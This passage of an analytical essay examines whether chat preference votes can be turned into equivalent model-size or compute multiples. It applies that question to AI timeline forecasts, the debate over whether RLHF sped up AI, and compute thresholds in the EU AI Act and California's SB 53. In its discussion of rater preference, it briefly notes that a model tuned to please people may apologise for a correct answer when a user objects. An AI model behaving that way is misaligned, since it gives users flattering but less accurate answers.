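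The Qwen models are the nearest thing to a size curve on the chart, because they come from one developer and one generation. The 122-billion-parameter model leads the 27-billion one by 12 points, or 18.3 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Gemma 4 31B leads the same 27-billion model by 47 points, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 57%. At 18.3 points per tenfold increase, a 47-point lead requires 2.57 tenfold increases, or about 370 times as many parameters. By this calculation, Gemma is equivalent to a Qwen model with 10 trillion parameters.

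A third Qwen model on the same chart changes the answer completely:

| Models that set the slope | Points per tenfold | Multiple for a 47-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B and 122B | 18 | 370 |
| Qwen3.5 27B and 397B | 39 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 397B | 66 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B and gpt-oss-120b | −77 | none |

The second row is the most sensible because it spans the widest range and requires little extrapolation. An analyst could even skip the slope, because the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model has almost exactly Gemma's score and is 13 times its size. With only the two smaller Qwen models, an analyst could tell that 370 might be far off only from the error bars. If each score had a standard error of 5 points, the 12-point gap between those two models would not differ significantly from zero, and Fieller's method would give a confidence interval for the multiple that starts at about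 19 and has no upper limit.

The scores also come from different periods. Arena added gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and Gemma in April 2026, and voters' prompts changed in between. Singh and colleagues simulated four models as the mix of tasks shifted from one kind to another, and found that retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of the others. They also found that Arena had nearly stopped showing voters 205 of 243 public models. Arena weights the votes to make up for uneven sampling, but a retired model has no results on newer prompts to weight.

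Google's Gemma models show that newer training can raise scores much more than added size does. Gemma 3 27B scored 1365, and Gemma 4 31B scored 87 points higher with 15% more parameters. That gain is equivalent to a 160-fold increase in size on the slope of 39, and a 56,000-fold increase on the slope of 18. Gemma 4 probably did not gain those points through style alone. It answered 84.3% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 42.4% for Gemma 3, and it can reason at length before it answers, which Gemma 3 could not.

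### Which parameters count

Most of the large models on Google's chart are mixtures of experts, which divide many of their parameters into blocks called experts and use only a few experts for each token. The chart uses the total number of parameters, which determines how much memory a model needs. The number of parameters active for each token largely determines how much computation that token takes.

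Counting only active parameters removes most of Gemma 4 31B's advantage. It uses all 31 billion parameters for every token, while DeepSeek V3, the model "20x its size", uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, or 1.2 times as many. Qwen3.5 397B uses 17 billion, so Gemma uses nearly twice as many active parameters to reach the same score. The smaller Gemma, which is also a mixture of experts, does much better on this count. With 3.8 billion active parameters, it outscored Qwen3.5 27B, which uses all 27 billion of its parameters.

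Scores do not track active parameters any better than they track total parameters. Among the three Qwen models, the one with the most active parameters has the lowest score.

Google had a good reason to compare models by total parameters, because it was addressing people who want to run a model on their own hardware. Both of the larger Gemma models fit on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and someone with one such processor would want to know that a model that fits gets about the same votes as one that doesn't. A company serving millions of users would care more about the computation per token and the number of tokens the model writes.

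### Tests of tasks and facts

Gemma's lead over the smallest Qwen model disappears on other tests. *Gemma 4* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gave Gemma 4 31B a score of 39 on the company's Intelligence Index. Qwen3.5 27B and DeepSeek V3.2, which Gemma had also beaten on Arena, both scored 42. Gemma was about level with Qwen on science questions and slightly ahead on two coding tests, but weaker on agentic tasks, which chat votes seldom test. However, it generated only 39 million tokens to complete the index, compared with Qwen's 98 million.

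Benchmark scores don't follow model size across developers either. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* gives the released Maverick (400 billion parameters) 132 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, level with DeepSeek V3 (671 billion) and Qwen3-8B (8 billion).

Knowledge of obscure facts follows size much more closely. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, starts from the idea that a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem but has to store a fact such as the year a little-known museum opened. Earlier research suggests that a model can store only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested them on 93 open models from 19 developers, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose linearly with the logarithm of size, which accounted for 91% of the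 variation.

The resulting estimates are still rough, with a 90% range for a single model that extends about threefold in each direction. A model that refuses many questions will also look smaller than it is. For mixtures of experts, total parameters predicted knowledge better than active ones, which makes sense if every expert can store facts. On Artificial Analysis' knowledge test, which penalises wrong answers, Gemma's two smallest models scored better than its largest, probably because they declined to answer more often. Li therefore counts only correct answers.

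Part of the close fit may be due to how Li selected the questions. He dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which favours questions that larger models do better on. But this is unlikely to explain a pattern that holds over four orders of magnitude and 19 developers, most of whose models played no part in the selection.

Li also found that newer models of a given size knew no more than older ones. The trend across 100 models was indistinguishable from zero, and about a tenth of what it would have been if knowledge had improved as fast as reasoning skills. Arena scores, by contrast, rose 87 points from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. Li's curve would put the size of a typical 31-billion-parameter model between 10 and 93 billion parameters. Gemma 4 31B is therefore unlikely to recall as many obscure facts as the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, even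 though voters rate the two as equals.

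## Use in forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasters predict AI abilities by extrapolating effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. A tuning method that makes a small model as good as one a hundred times larger would seem to belong in that factor. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a hundredfold gain equals two years of progress, so forecasters need to know whether preference votes can establish a gain that large.

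### Counting orders of magnitude

The best-known forecast to cite the InstructGPT comparison is *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that growth in training compute and better algorithms each add about half an order of magnitude a year. A third kind of progress, which he calls "unhobbling", lets a model use abilities it already has. His examples include RLHF, step-by-step reasoning and access to tools.

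By his estimate, the effective compute of base models rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He expected about five more by the end of 2027, and thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could then do the work of an AI researcher. (Two trends of half an order of magnitude a year add up to only four in the four years he mentions, but the end of 2027 is nearly five years after GPT-4's release.)

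Aschenbrenner discussed InstructGPT under "unhobbling". He wrote that human raters liked a small model with RLHF as much as an untuned model more than 100 times its size, and called this a great quantification of how RLHF had made models useful. He also wrote that unhobbling gains are hard to put on the same scale as compute and algorithms. He left them out of both his graph and his total of five orders of magnitude, so that total doesn't depend on the InstructGPT comparison.

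The gains still matter to his conclusion. He described them as roughly similar in size to the growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency, and his argument relied on further unhobbling to turn chatbots into agents that could do a remote worker's job.

His unit is open to criticism because a factor of ten must refer to some quantity. For compute, it means ten times the arithmetic operations; for algorithms, a tenth of the operations for the same result; and for unhobbling, a compute-equivalent gain. All three can be stated in training compute, so the unit isn't meaningless, but the unhobbling gain depends on the task and on a curve that the InstructGPT votes don't provide.

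### Votes and prices as measures of size

Situational Awareness lists unhobbling gains that were measured in different ways. Its figure for RLHF is based on raters' preferences, while its figure for step-by-step reasoning, a gain of more than tenfold, is based on mathematics and reasoning problems. The survey by Davidson and colleagues, which Aschenbrenner also cites, found typical gains of 5 to 30 times on benchmarks.

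He estimates that between GPT-2 and GPT-4, algorithms contributed a factor of 10 to 100 and raw compute a factor of 3,000 to 10,000. The gain from a typical technique in the survey is therefore about as large as the gain from algorithms but far smaller than the gain from compute. Multiplying 100 for RLHF by 10 for reasoning and 5 for one more technique would give 5,000, but no single task would have shown that gain.

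Aschenbrenner has better evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On METR's tests of longer tasks, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time and the publicly released version 20%. Better post-training, tools and supporting software raised this to nearly 40%. These results count completed tasks, so they don't depend on raters' tastes. They show that post-training can matter a great deal, but they don't give an equivalent multiple of compute.

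Rater preference is weaker evidence of capability. A model trained to please people may apologise for a correct answer when a user objects, and some raters will prefer that response. Aschenbrenner specified that the hundredfold figure referred to preference, and he described RLHF as releasing abilities the model already had. It would be a mistake to add his two orders of magnitude to a forecast of what models can do.

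He also used the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where updates to GPT-4 after its release raised its score by nearly 100 points. He compared this gain to the gap between Claude 3 Haiku and "the much larger" Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic charged about 50 times as much for Opus as for Haiku. If price is proportional to size, 100 points correspond to a 50-fold increase in size, and each tenfold increase adds about 59 points.

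Other prices in the same essay contradict that slope. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash cost 57 to 85 times less than the original GPT-4. The slope implies that GPT-4 should have led Flash by 103 to 114 points, but Flash ranked higher. GPT-4 also launched at about the same price as GPT-3, although its training took roughly 30 to 130 times as much compute. Prices are a better guide within one company's generation of models, as with Haiku and Opus, but they also reflect competition, profit margins and how efficiently the company runs each model.

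Even if the price ratio exactly equaled the parameter ratio, training compute would differ by a factor of 2,500 if the training text had grown in proportion to the parameters. The same 100 points could therefore count as 1.7 orders of magnitude in parameters or 3.4 in training compute.

The updates to GPT-4 improved its problem-solving as well as its style. Its score on competition mathematics problems rose from about 50% to 72%, and its score on PhD-level science questions rose from about 40% to 50%. These scores support Aschenbrenner's view that post-training substantially improved GPT-4, and they do not depend on converting votes or prices into equivalent gains in model size.

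### A change that happens once

InstructGPT measured the gain from turning a base model into an assistant, a one-time change. Aschenbrenner forecast another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which included this change. If the change was worth a factor of 100, the whole jump was about seven orders of magnitude, with five from compute and algorithms and two from tuning. Another five from compute and algorithms would then be two orders of magnitude short of an equal jump. A larger multiple for InstructGPT therefore makes the forecast later, unless new ways of unlocking models' abilities bring gains of similar size.

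Aschenbrenner argued that further gains would come, because the models of 2024 still had obvious handicaps. They had no long-term memory, could not use a computer as people do, and mostly answered without thinking first. He also cited Jones's finding that, in the game Hex, about 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play can replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If something similar held for language models, he wrote, thinking for 10,000 times as many tokens might be worth about 1,000 times the pretraining compute.

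Reasoning models appeared within months, so he was right that an important gain of this kind was coming. The gain seems to have been smaller than the Hex exchange rate implies. At that rate, the longer output of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode would be equivalent to 7 to 12 times the training compute. Ho and Berg's central estimate leaves only about a threefold gain for the extra thinking, though their estimates ranged widely.

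Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, mainly disputed the essay's comparison of GPT-4 to a smart high-school student and its optimism about reasoning, training data and fabricated answers. Kannegieter also argued that unhobbling would not be enough, because access to tools does not teach a model which information to trust, and RLHF had improved models without giving any reason to expect fabricated answers to end. Kannegieter added that many of the essay's arguments for future gains were conditional, with phrases such as "it could" and "it actually seems possible", and that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

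Some of Kannegieter's examples of what models could not do are now outdated, and the claim that they cannot reason looks much weaker than it did in 2024. The objection to conditional arguments has held up better. Aschenbrenner accepted that his error bars were large, that unhobbling might stop at "expert chatbots", and that such gains "are likely finite". The preference votes in InstructGPT could not be used to estimate how many of those gains remained.

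### How fast algorithms improve

A forecaster who extrapolates effective compute needs a yearly rate of improvement more than a one-time multiple. Researchers usually define this rate as the factor by which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls each year. The standard estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, was about threefold for pretraining. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, found a much faster rate for models released from 2023 to 2025. These are the main estimates, with the ranges their authors gave:

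| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range | Measure of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | Error in predicting text |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 2 to 50 | Index of many benchmarks |
| MIRI, median | 16 | | Index of ten benchmarks |
| MIRI, weighted average | 57 | | Index of ten benchmarks |
| MIRI, overall judgment | 20 | 2 to 200 | Judgment from the above and earlier work |
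| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | Judgment, including post-training |

These figures come from benchmark scores, not preference votes. For each of a series of scores on the benchmark index, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly saving in compute. These savings ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which is why the median and the weighted average differ so much.

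As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, came out seven and a half months later and scored higher. This implies that the training compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of about 40 a year. But the newer model was more expensive to use, because it wrote far more tokens per answer.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the results were too sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter. He first attributed this to two unusually inefficient models, but withdrew that claim after Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44 instead of 57, with the median unchanged. Shah still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and partly because reasoning models shift costs from training to use. But he agreed that threefold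 was too low.

Scher's rate may well also be too high for forecasts of new abilities. As *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* explains, it measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. Developers can reduce that compute partly by training small models on the answers of large ones, as the ChatGPT imitators did, but a developer trying to reach an ability for the first time has no stronger model to copy.

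There is much less evidence on post-training alone. To estimate its yearly rate of progress, an analyst would have to know how often useful techniques appear and how well they combine, and choose a typical task on which to measure them. Epoch AI lists only one yearly figure, an informal estimate of threefold from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning. Epoch AI says developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to work out a reliable trend.

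*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) puts RLHF among changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". It estimates that, apart from the Transformer and well-chosen training settings, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than about a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. Better data explains much of the remaining progress. As a check, it compares the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019, about $43,000, with the $73 cost of training nanochat, a 2026 model that matches it. This 600-fold saving over seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, includes the effect of cheaper hardware.

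Excluding RLHF seems too strict. When a small tuned model matches a larger base model on a benchmark, the difference in compute is a measurable saving on that benchmark. But that saving does not apply to other tasks, and forecasts usually need one factor for all tasks.

The choice of baseline matters for ordinary algorithms, as it did for InstructGPT. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, explains that progress can look exponential against one reference algorithm and zero against another.

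### What recent timeline models use

Recent forecasts mostly avoid this problem by starting from tasks that models can complete. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI could replace all of a leading AI company's programmers. It sets the effective compute required by extrapolating a benchmark score, METR's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do the programming tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. Many of the forecast's other parameters are its makers' guesses, but none of the inputs they describe is a preference win rate.

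*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also uses time horizon as its measure of ability, and assumes that progress in algorithms depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts later, once AI has automated AI research, and examines how much that would speed up progress, whether the speed-up would reinforce itself, and how far software is from its limits. It measures progress by how efficiently models reach a given level of performance, so raters' votes have no direct use there either.

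AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two more ways of setting the requirement. One uses revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Uplift depends partly on human judgment, because some of the evidence comes from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up. Their estimates rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. A METR study had measured only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought that result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

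These judgments can change the forecast considerably. In a simplified version of the model, uplift minus one doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project put present uplift at 2, so uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months. It would take 13 months if present uplift were 4, the survey's figure, and 33 months if it were 1.2. An employee's estimate of time saved is more relevant to automated programming than a vote between two chat answers, but it has some of the same weaknesses.

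AI Futures Project now displays a benchmark index by default instead of effective compute. It says that effective compute has no meaning without a measure of equal capability, and that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". The index still rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, like the straight size curve behind M = 10^(D/b), but benchmarks rather than votes set its slope.

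METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, has eight parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. It assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026 and that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, so effective compute initially grows 13-fold. Kwa calls the parameter values "basically educated guesses", and they include no preference data. The share of AI research tasks that AI can automate is

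f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀ / E)^v)

where E is effective compute and E₅₀ is the amount needed to automate half the tasks. This has the same form as the win-rate formula for Connect Four, with v at about 0.35 in the middle of Kwa's range instead of 0.88.

Kwa sets the present automated share at 25% to 50%, based on what AI could already do in January 2026. That starting point already includes any gain from InstructGPT, so changing InstructGPT's multiple from 100 to 3,900 would not change the forecast. Only new gains would change it. Starting from 50%, a new technique worth 5 times the compute would raise the automated share to 64%, one worth 100 times to 83%, and one worth 3,900 times to 95%.

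### How far a multiple moves the date

The effect on a simple forecast is easy to calculate. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a one-time gain worth M times the compute brings every later threshold forward by

log(M) / log(g) years

Suppose a forecaster thinks some ability requires 100,000 times the effective compute available in January 2027. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the rate Forethought gives for recent years, the ability arrives in January 2032. A new post-training gain worth 5 times the compute would move the date to spring 2031. A 100-fold gain would move it to January 2030, and a 3,900-fold gain to about June 2028.

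The shift is larger when growth is slow:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | M = 5 | M = 100 | M = 3,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times (half an order of magnitude) | 1.4 years | 4.0 years | 7.2 years |
| 10 times | 0.7 years | 2.0 years | 3.6 years |
| 13 times (METR's initial rate) | 0.6 years | 1.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 18 times (five orders of magnitude in four years) | 0.6 years | 1.6 years | 2.9 years |

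If growth is tenfold a year, the 780-fold gap between multiples of 5 and 3,900 amounts to almost three years. That is a large difference for a five-year forecast, particularly when the larger multiple comes from multiplying ratios between the model sizes that OpenAI happened to test.

The table applies only if the forecast has not already counted the gain and the gain helps with the ability being forecast. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year already includes post-training, so a forecaster who uses it and adds a separate multiple for post-training would count the same gains twice. Aschenbrenner based his rate of half an order of magnitude a year on image recognition and the pretraining of language models, so he had good reason to treat unhobbling separately.

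Small gains that repeat every year can matter as much as one large gain. If post-training added a further threefold gain every year, as in Anthropic's informal estimate, growth would rise from tenfold to thirtyfold a year, and the ability in the example would arrive 1.6 years earlier. That is more than twice the effect of a single fivefold gain and close to that of a single hundredfold gain.

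## Use in arguments about safety spending and regulation

A multiple large enough to move a forecast by years could also affect how AI companies divide their budgets and which models governments regulate. OpenAI's researchers used the hundredfold comparison to argue for more spending on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Davidson and colleagues used their compute-equivalent gains to argue that laws based on training compute do not account for cheap ways to make a model more capable.

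### Tuning or a larger model?

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while training the largest InstructGPT took 60 and the supervised model of the same size took 4.9. Since human feedback had helped users more than a hundredfold increase in model size did, Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing more in the alignment of existing models was, "right now", more cost-effective than training larger ones.

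The hundredfold comparison covered models only up to 175 billion parameters, but OpenAI was choosing whether to train something larger. The largest InstructGPT led plain GPT-3 by about 300 Elo points, so a GPT-3 a hundred times larger would have caught up only if it gained 150 points per tenfold increase in size. That seems unlikely, since the votes on smaller versions suggest a gain of 50 or less. But InstructGPT led GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt by only 155 points, and a gain of 78 points per tenfold increase would have closed that gap. Anthropic's 2021 study of prompted models found gains of 58 and 180, so the hundredfold claim could be false at this scale when the comparison is with a well-prompted GPT-3.

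The spending argument holds even if the multiple is far below 100, though. Both stages of tuning together took at most 65 petaflop/s-days, or 1.8% of GPT-3's training compute. If OpenAI had used that compute for more pretraining, GPT-3 would have gained about 1.4 points even at the slope of 180. Considering compute alone, tuning was the better use if it was worth more than a 1.018-fold increase in training compute, and it almost certainly was.

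Tuning also meant paying contractors, but the paper reports neither their wages nor the total bill. If GPT-3 cost $5 million to train, and the 40 or so contractors worked full time for three months at $15 an hour, tuning would have cost about $90,000 in computing and $310,000 in wages. The total, mostly wages, would be only 8% of the cost of training GPT-3, though researchers' salaries would raise it further.

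A bigger weakness is that the paper recommends *increasing* investment in alignment but measures only the effect of the first 65 petaflop/s-days of tuning. A second round of tuning would not add another 300 points. To compare further spending on feedback with further spending on model size, OpenAI would have needed to know how much twice as many rankings, or better-paid raters, improved the model.

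Companies can also both enlarge a model and tune it on human preferences. The compute needed for tuning grows roughly in proportion to model size, so a GPT-3 with ten times the parameters, trained on the same text, would have taken 36,400 petaflop/s-days to train and about 650 to tune. A company that could afford the training would be unlikely to skip the tuning. OpenAI later did both with GPT-4.

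It is also debatable how much of this spending was on safety. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT models produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but without that instruction the advantage disappeared. They did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of bias, and when told to be as biased as possible, they were more toxic than GPT-3 models of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse. The votes are good evidence that OpenAI's customers got a better product for little money, but much weaker evidence that a dollar spent on RLHF reduces harm more than a dollar spent on something else.

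### Did RLHF speed up AI development?

If RLHF made such a large difference to customers, it was also commercially valuable. Some people concerned about AI risk think developing it was a mistake, because alignment researchers made AI more profitable, which attracted investment and brought dangerous systems closer. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI and helped write the InstructGPT paper, responded to this criticism in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

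Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' revenue, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it anyway as it became more important. He thought it unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want, and compared this to opposing a better tax code so that taxes would stay painful and unpopular. He added that a delay might be followed by a faster and more abrupt catch-up once people realised what the models could do. In a later footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by "a few days".

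Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and he thought its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and that most of its success was due to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and trained for conversation, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained only on good example dialogues would have had much the same effect.

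This dispute depends on how much RLHF improved on the next best method, supervised training, rather than on plain GPT-3. The largest InstructGPT beat a supervised model of the same size 73% of the time. That is a nontrivial improvement, but raters' votes on responses to customers' requests can't measure how many users or investors a supervised chatbot would have attracted. One commenter on the post argued that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose erratic behaviour in early 2023 made it look commercially unviable, showed what happened without RLHF, but the commenter was guessing about how Microsoft had trained it.

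Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside large companies, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano found this plausible and estimated that the increase might speed up progress by a week or two. Habryka thought this money would accelerate AI more than most investment, perhaps three to five times as much, and saw some chance that ChatGPT had greatly affected competition between companies.

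A rough calculation gives similar figures. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and rises in proportion to investment. A lasting 2% to 5% increase in investment would then bring later developments forward by three to eight days, or by nine days to five weeks with Habryka's extra factor. Treating RLHF as a hundredfold gain in effective compute would instead give two years. Neither side argued for a central estimate anywhere near that, and neither used preference votes to make its case.

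Still, anyone who cites the hundredfold figure as a reason to fund RLHF should take the worry about acceleration seriously. The figure measures how much more useful the model became to customers, and more useful products attract investment.

### What a compute threshold misses

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, and assess and reduce any "systemic risks" from the model, such as serious threats to public safety.

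Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the threshold, and then uses another 1.8% of that compute for tuning. The total is still about half the threshold. But if the tuning improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, the model performs like one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well above the threshold.

Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but tuning one often costs less than 1% as much, so many more could add dangerous abilities to an existing model. Some additions are narrow, as when one research team connected a language model to laboratory robots that synthesise chemicals. A regulator who monitored only large purchases or rentals of AI chips would miss such changes. Davidson and colleagues considered this a serious gap and wanted rules for post-training and deployment as well as for training.

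They also recommended that developers test a model for dangerous abilities with the best available tools and tuning, and treat the results as a minimum estimate of its abilities. Protective measures should start below the level of ability that would be dangerous, leaving a safety buffer for later improvements. They cited as an example Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Developers could use smaller buffers if they monitored how customers used the model and blocked risky changes, which is much harder once anyone can download the model.

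Regulators can't set such a buffer by dividing the compute threshold by a preference multiple. A multiple of 100 would lower the EU's threshold to 10²³ operations, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A multiple of 3,900 would lower it to 2.6 × 10²¹, barely above the training compute of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 2020. A multiple of five would give a more workable 2 × 10²⁴, but the right divisor would still depend on the danger being regulated.

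Defenders of compute thresholds mostly present them as a first filter. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls them a starting point for finding potentially high-risk models and triggering closer scrutiny, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses using them to decide which models must be reported and evaluated. A major practical advantage is that developers plan their compute before training starts, so they can notify a regulator before there is a model to test. Preference win rates cannot be measured until the model has produced answers to compare.

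Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere is a developer with an interest in lighter rules, but the point is sound. If a compute threshold is used as a first filter, some harmless models above it are tolerable, because further tests can clear them. Dangerous models below it are a bigger problem, because they may never be tested.

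In the EU, the more immediate complaint is that the threshold covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. Raising the threshold would reduce that number, but it could also exempt more models that become dangerous through tuning.

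### How the rules count tuning

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, developers should count their own fine-tuning towards the 10²⁵ operations, along with the compute used to generate private training data, including examples they later discard. They need not count the compute used to train a reward model or run safety tests. A developer who trains a small model to imitate a large one can also leave out the compute used to train the large one.

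These rules count computing operations regardless of what they achieve. Tuning like InstructGPT's would barely change the total, and the Commission accepts estimates that are off by as much as 30%, a margin many times larger than the compute such tuning requires.

A different rule applies when one company modifies another's model. The modifier generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model, and it did not want to penalise people for modifying models of any particular size.

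Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took about one-nineteenth of the compute needed to reach that limit. None of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed would have reached it either, since the most compute-intensive used about 10% of the original training compute. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The one-third rule is only an indicator of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the European Commission could argue that a dangerous change below the threshold still counts as significant. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding, but they guide enforcement, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

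The Act also allows exceptions to the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. A developer above it can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and should support the argument with actual or forecast benchmark results. These rules do not use preference multiples. A developer could presumably submit a poor Arena score as further evidence, but it would be weak evidence, because a model can be unpleasant to chat with and still be very good at finding flaws in software.

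California's SB 53 takes a similar approach with a higher threshold. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. New York's legislature rewrote its RAISE Act along the same lines. California's rule counts the compute used for tuning but not how much the tuning improves the model. A model pretrained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations would cross the threshold with 1.8% more compute for tuning. With the same proportion of tuning, a model pretrained with half as many operations would stay far below the threshold, however much raters liked the result.

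### Effective compute as a trigger for tests

AI companies' safety policies have come closer to using an equivalent gain. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required new tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 required them after every twofold increase. Both companies have since rewritten these policies.

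A policy like this needs a way to convert better training into compute, and the choice of multiple makes a large difference. If tuning is worth five times the compute, it counts as one fourfold step or two twofold steps. A multiple of 100 gives three fourfold steps or six twofold ones, and 3,900 gives almost six or almost twelve. Overestimating the multiple is fairly harmless here because it mainly leads to unnecessary testing, but underestimating it could mean that nobody tests a model that has become much more capable.

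Neither company based its trigger on preference votes. Anthropic suggested tracking capabilities through measures such as the model's error in predicting text. That measure can miss the effect of tuning almost entirely, as it did for most of InstructGPT's supervised training. Anthropic's policy therefore also required tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. A fixed schedule is cruder than a compute multiple, but it works without an estimate of how much compute the tuning is equivalent to.

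Regulators could also measure capabilities directly. A proposal in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC), combines scores on tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming into one measure, which could identify models with high-impact capabilities. Another study, listed by the JRC (2025), considers when changes in behaviour should make a modified model count as a new one. A rule based on behaviour could cover modifications that use too little compute to reach the one-third limit.

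A combined score would be better than a preference vote but still a poor measure of specific dangers, since a model tuned to help with chemical synthesis might score no higher on general mathematics and programming. To measure those dangers, developers need to test the model on the dangerous task itself, or a safe substitute, before and after tuning.

A developer can set a safety buffer in the same units as the test. Better post-training and tools multiplied GPT-4's odds of success on METR's longer tasks by about 2.7. Suppose a developer considers a 50% success rate on a set of dangerous tasks unacceptable, and expects future tuning to help about as much as it did in METR's tests. Protective measures should then begin at a 27% success rate. If a new technique helped more, the developer would have to revise that figure, but could do so by rerunning the same tasks, without estimating how large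 an untuned model would need to be to match the result.
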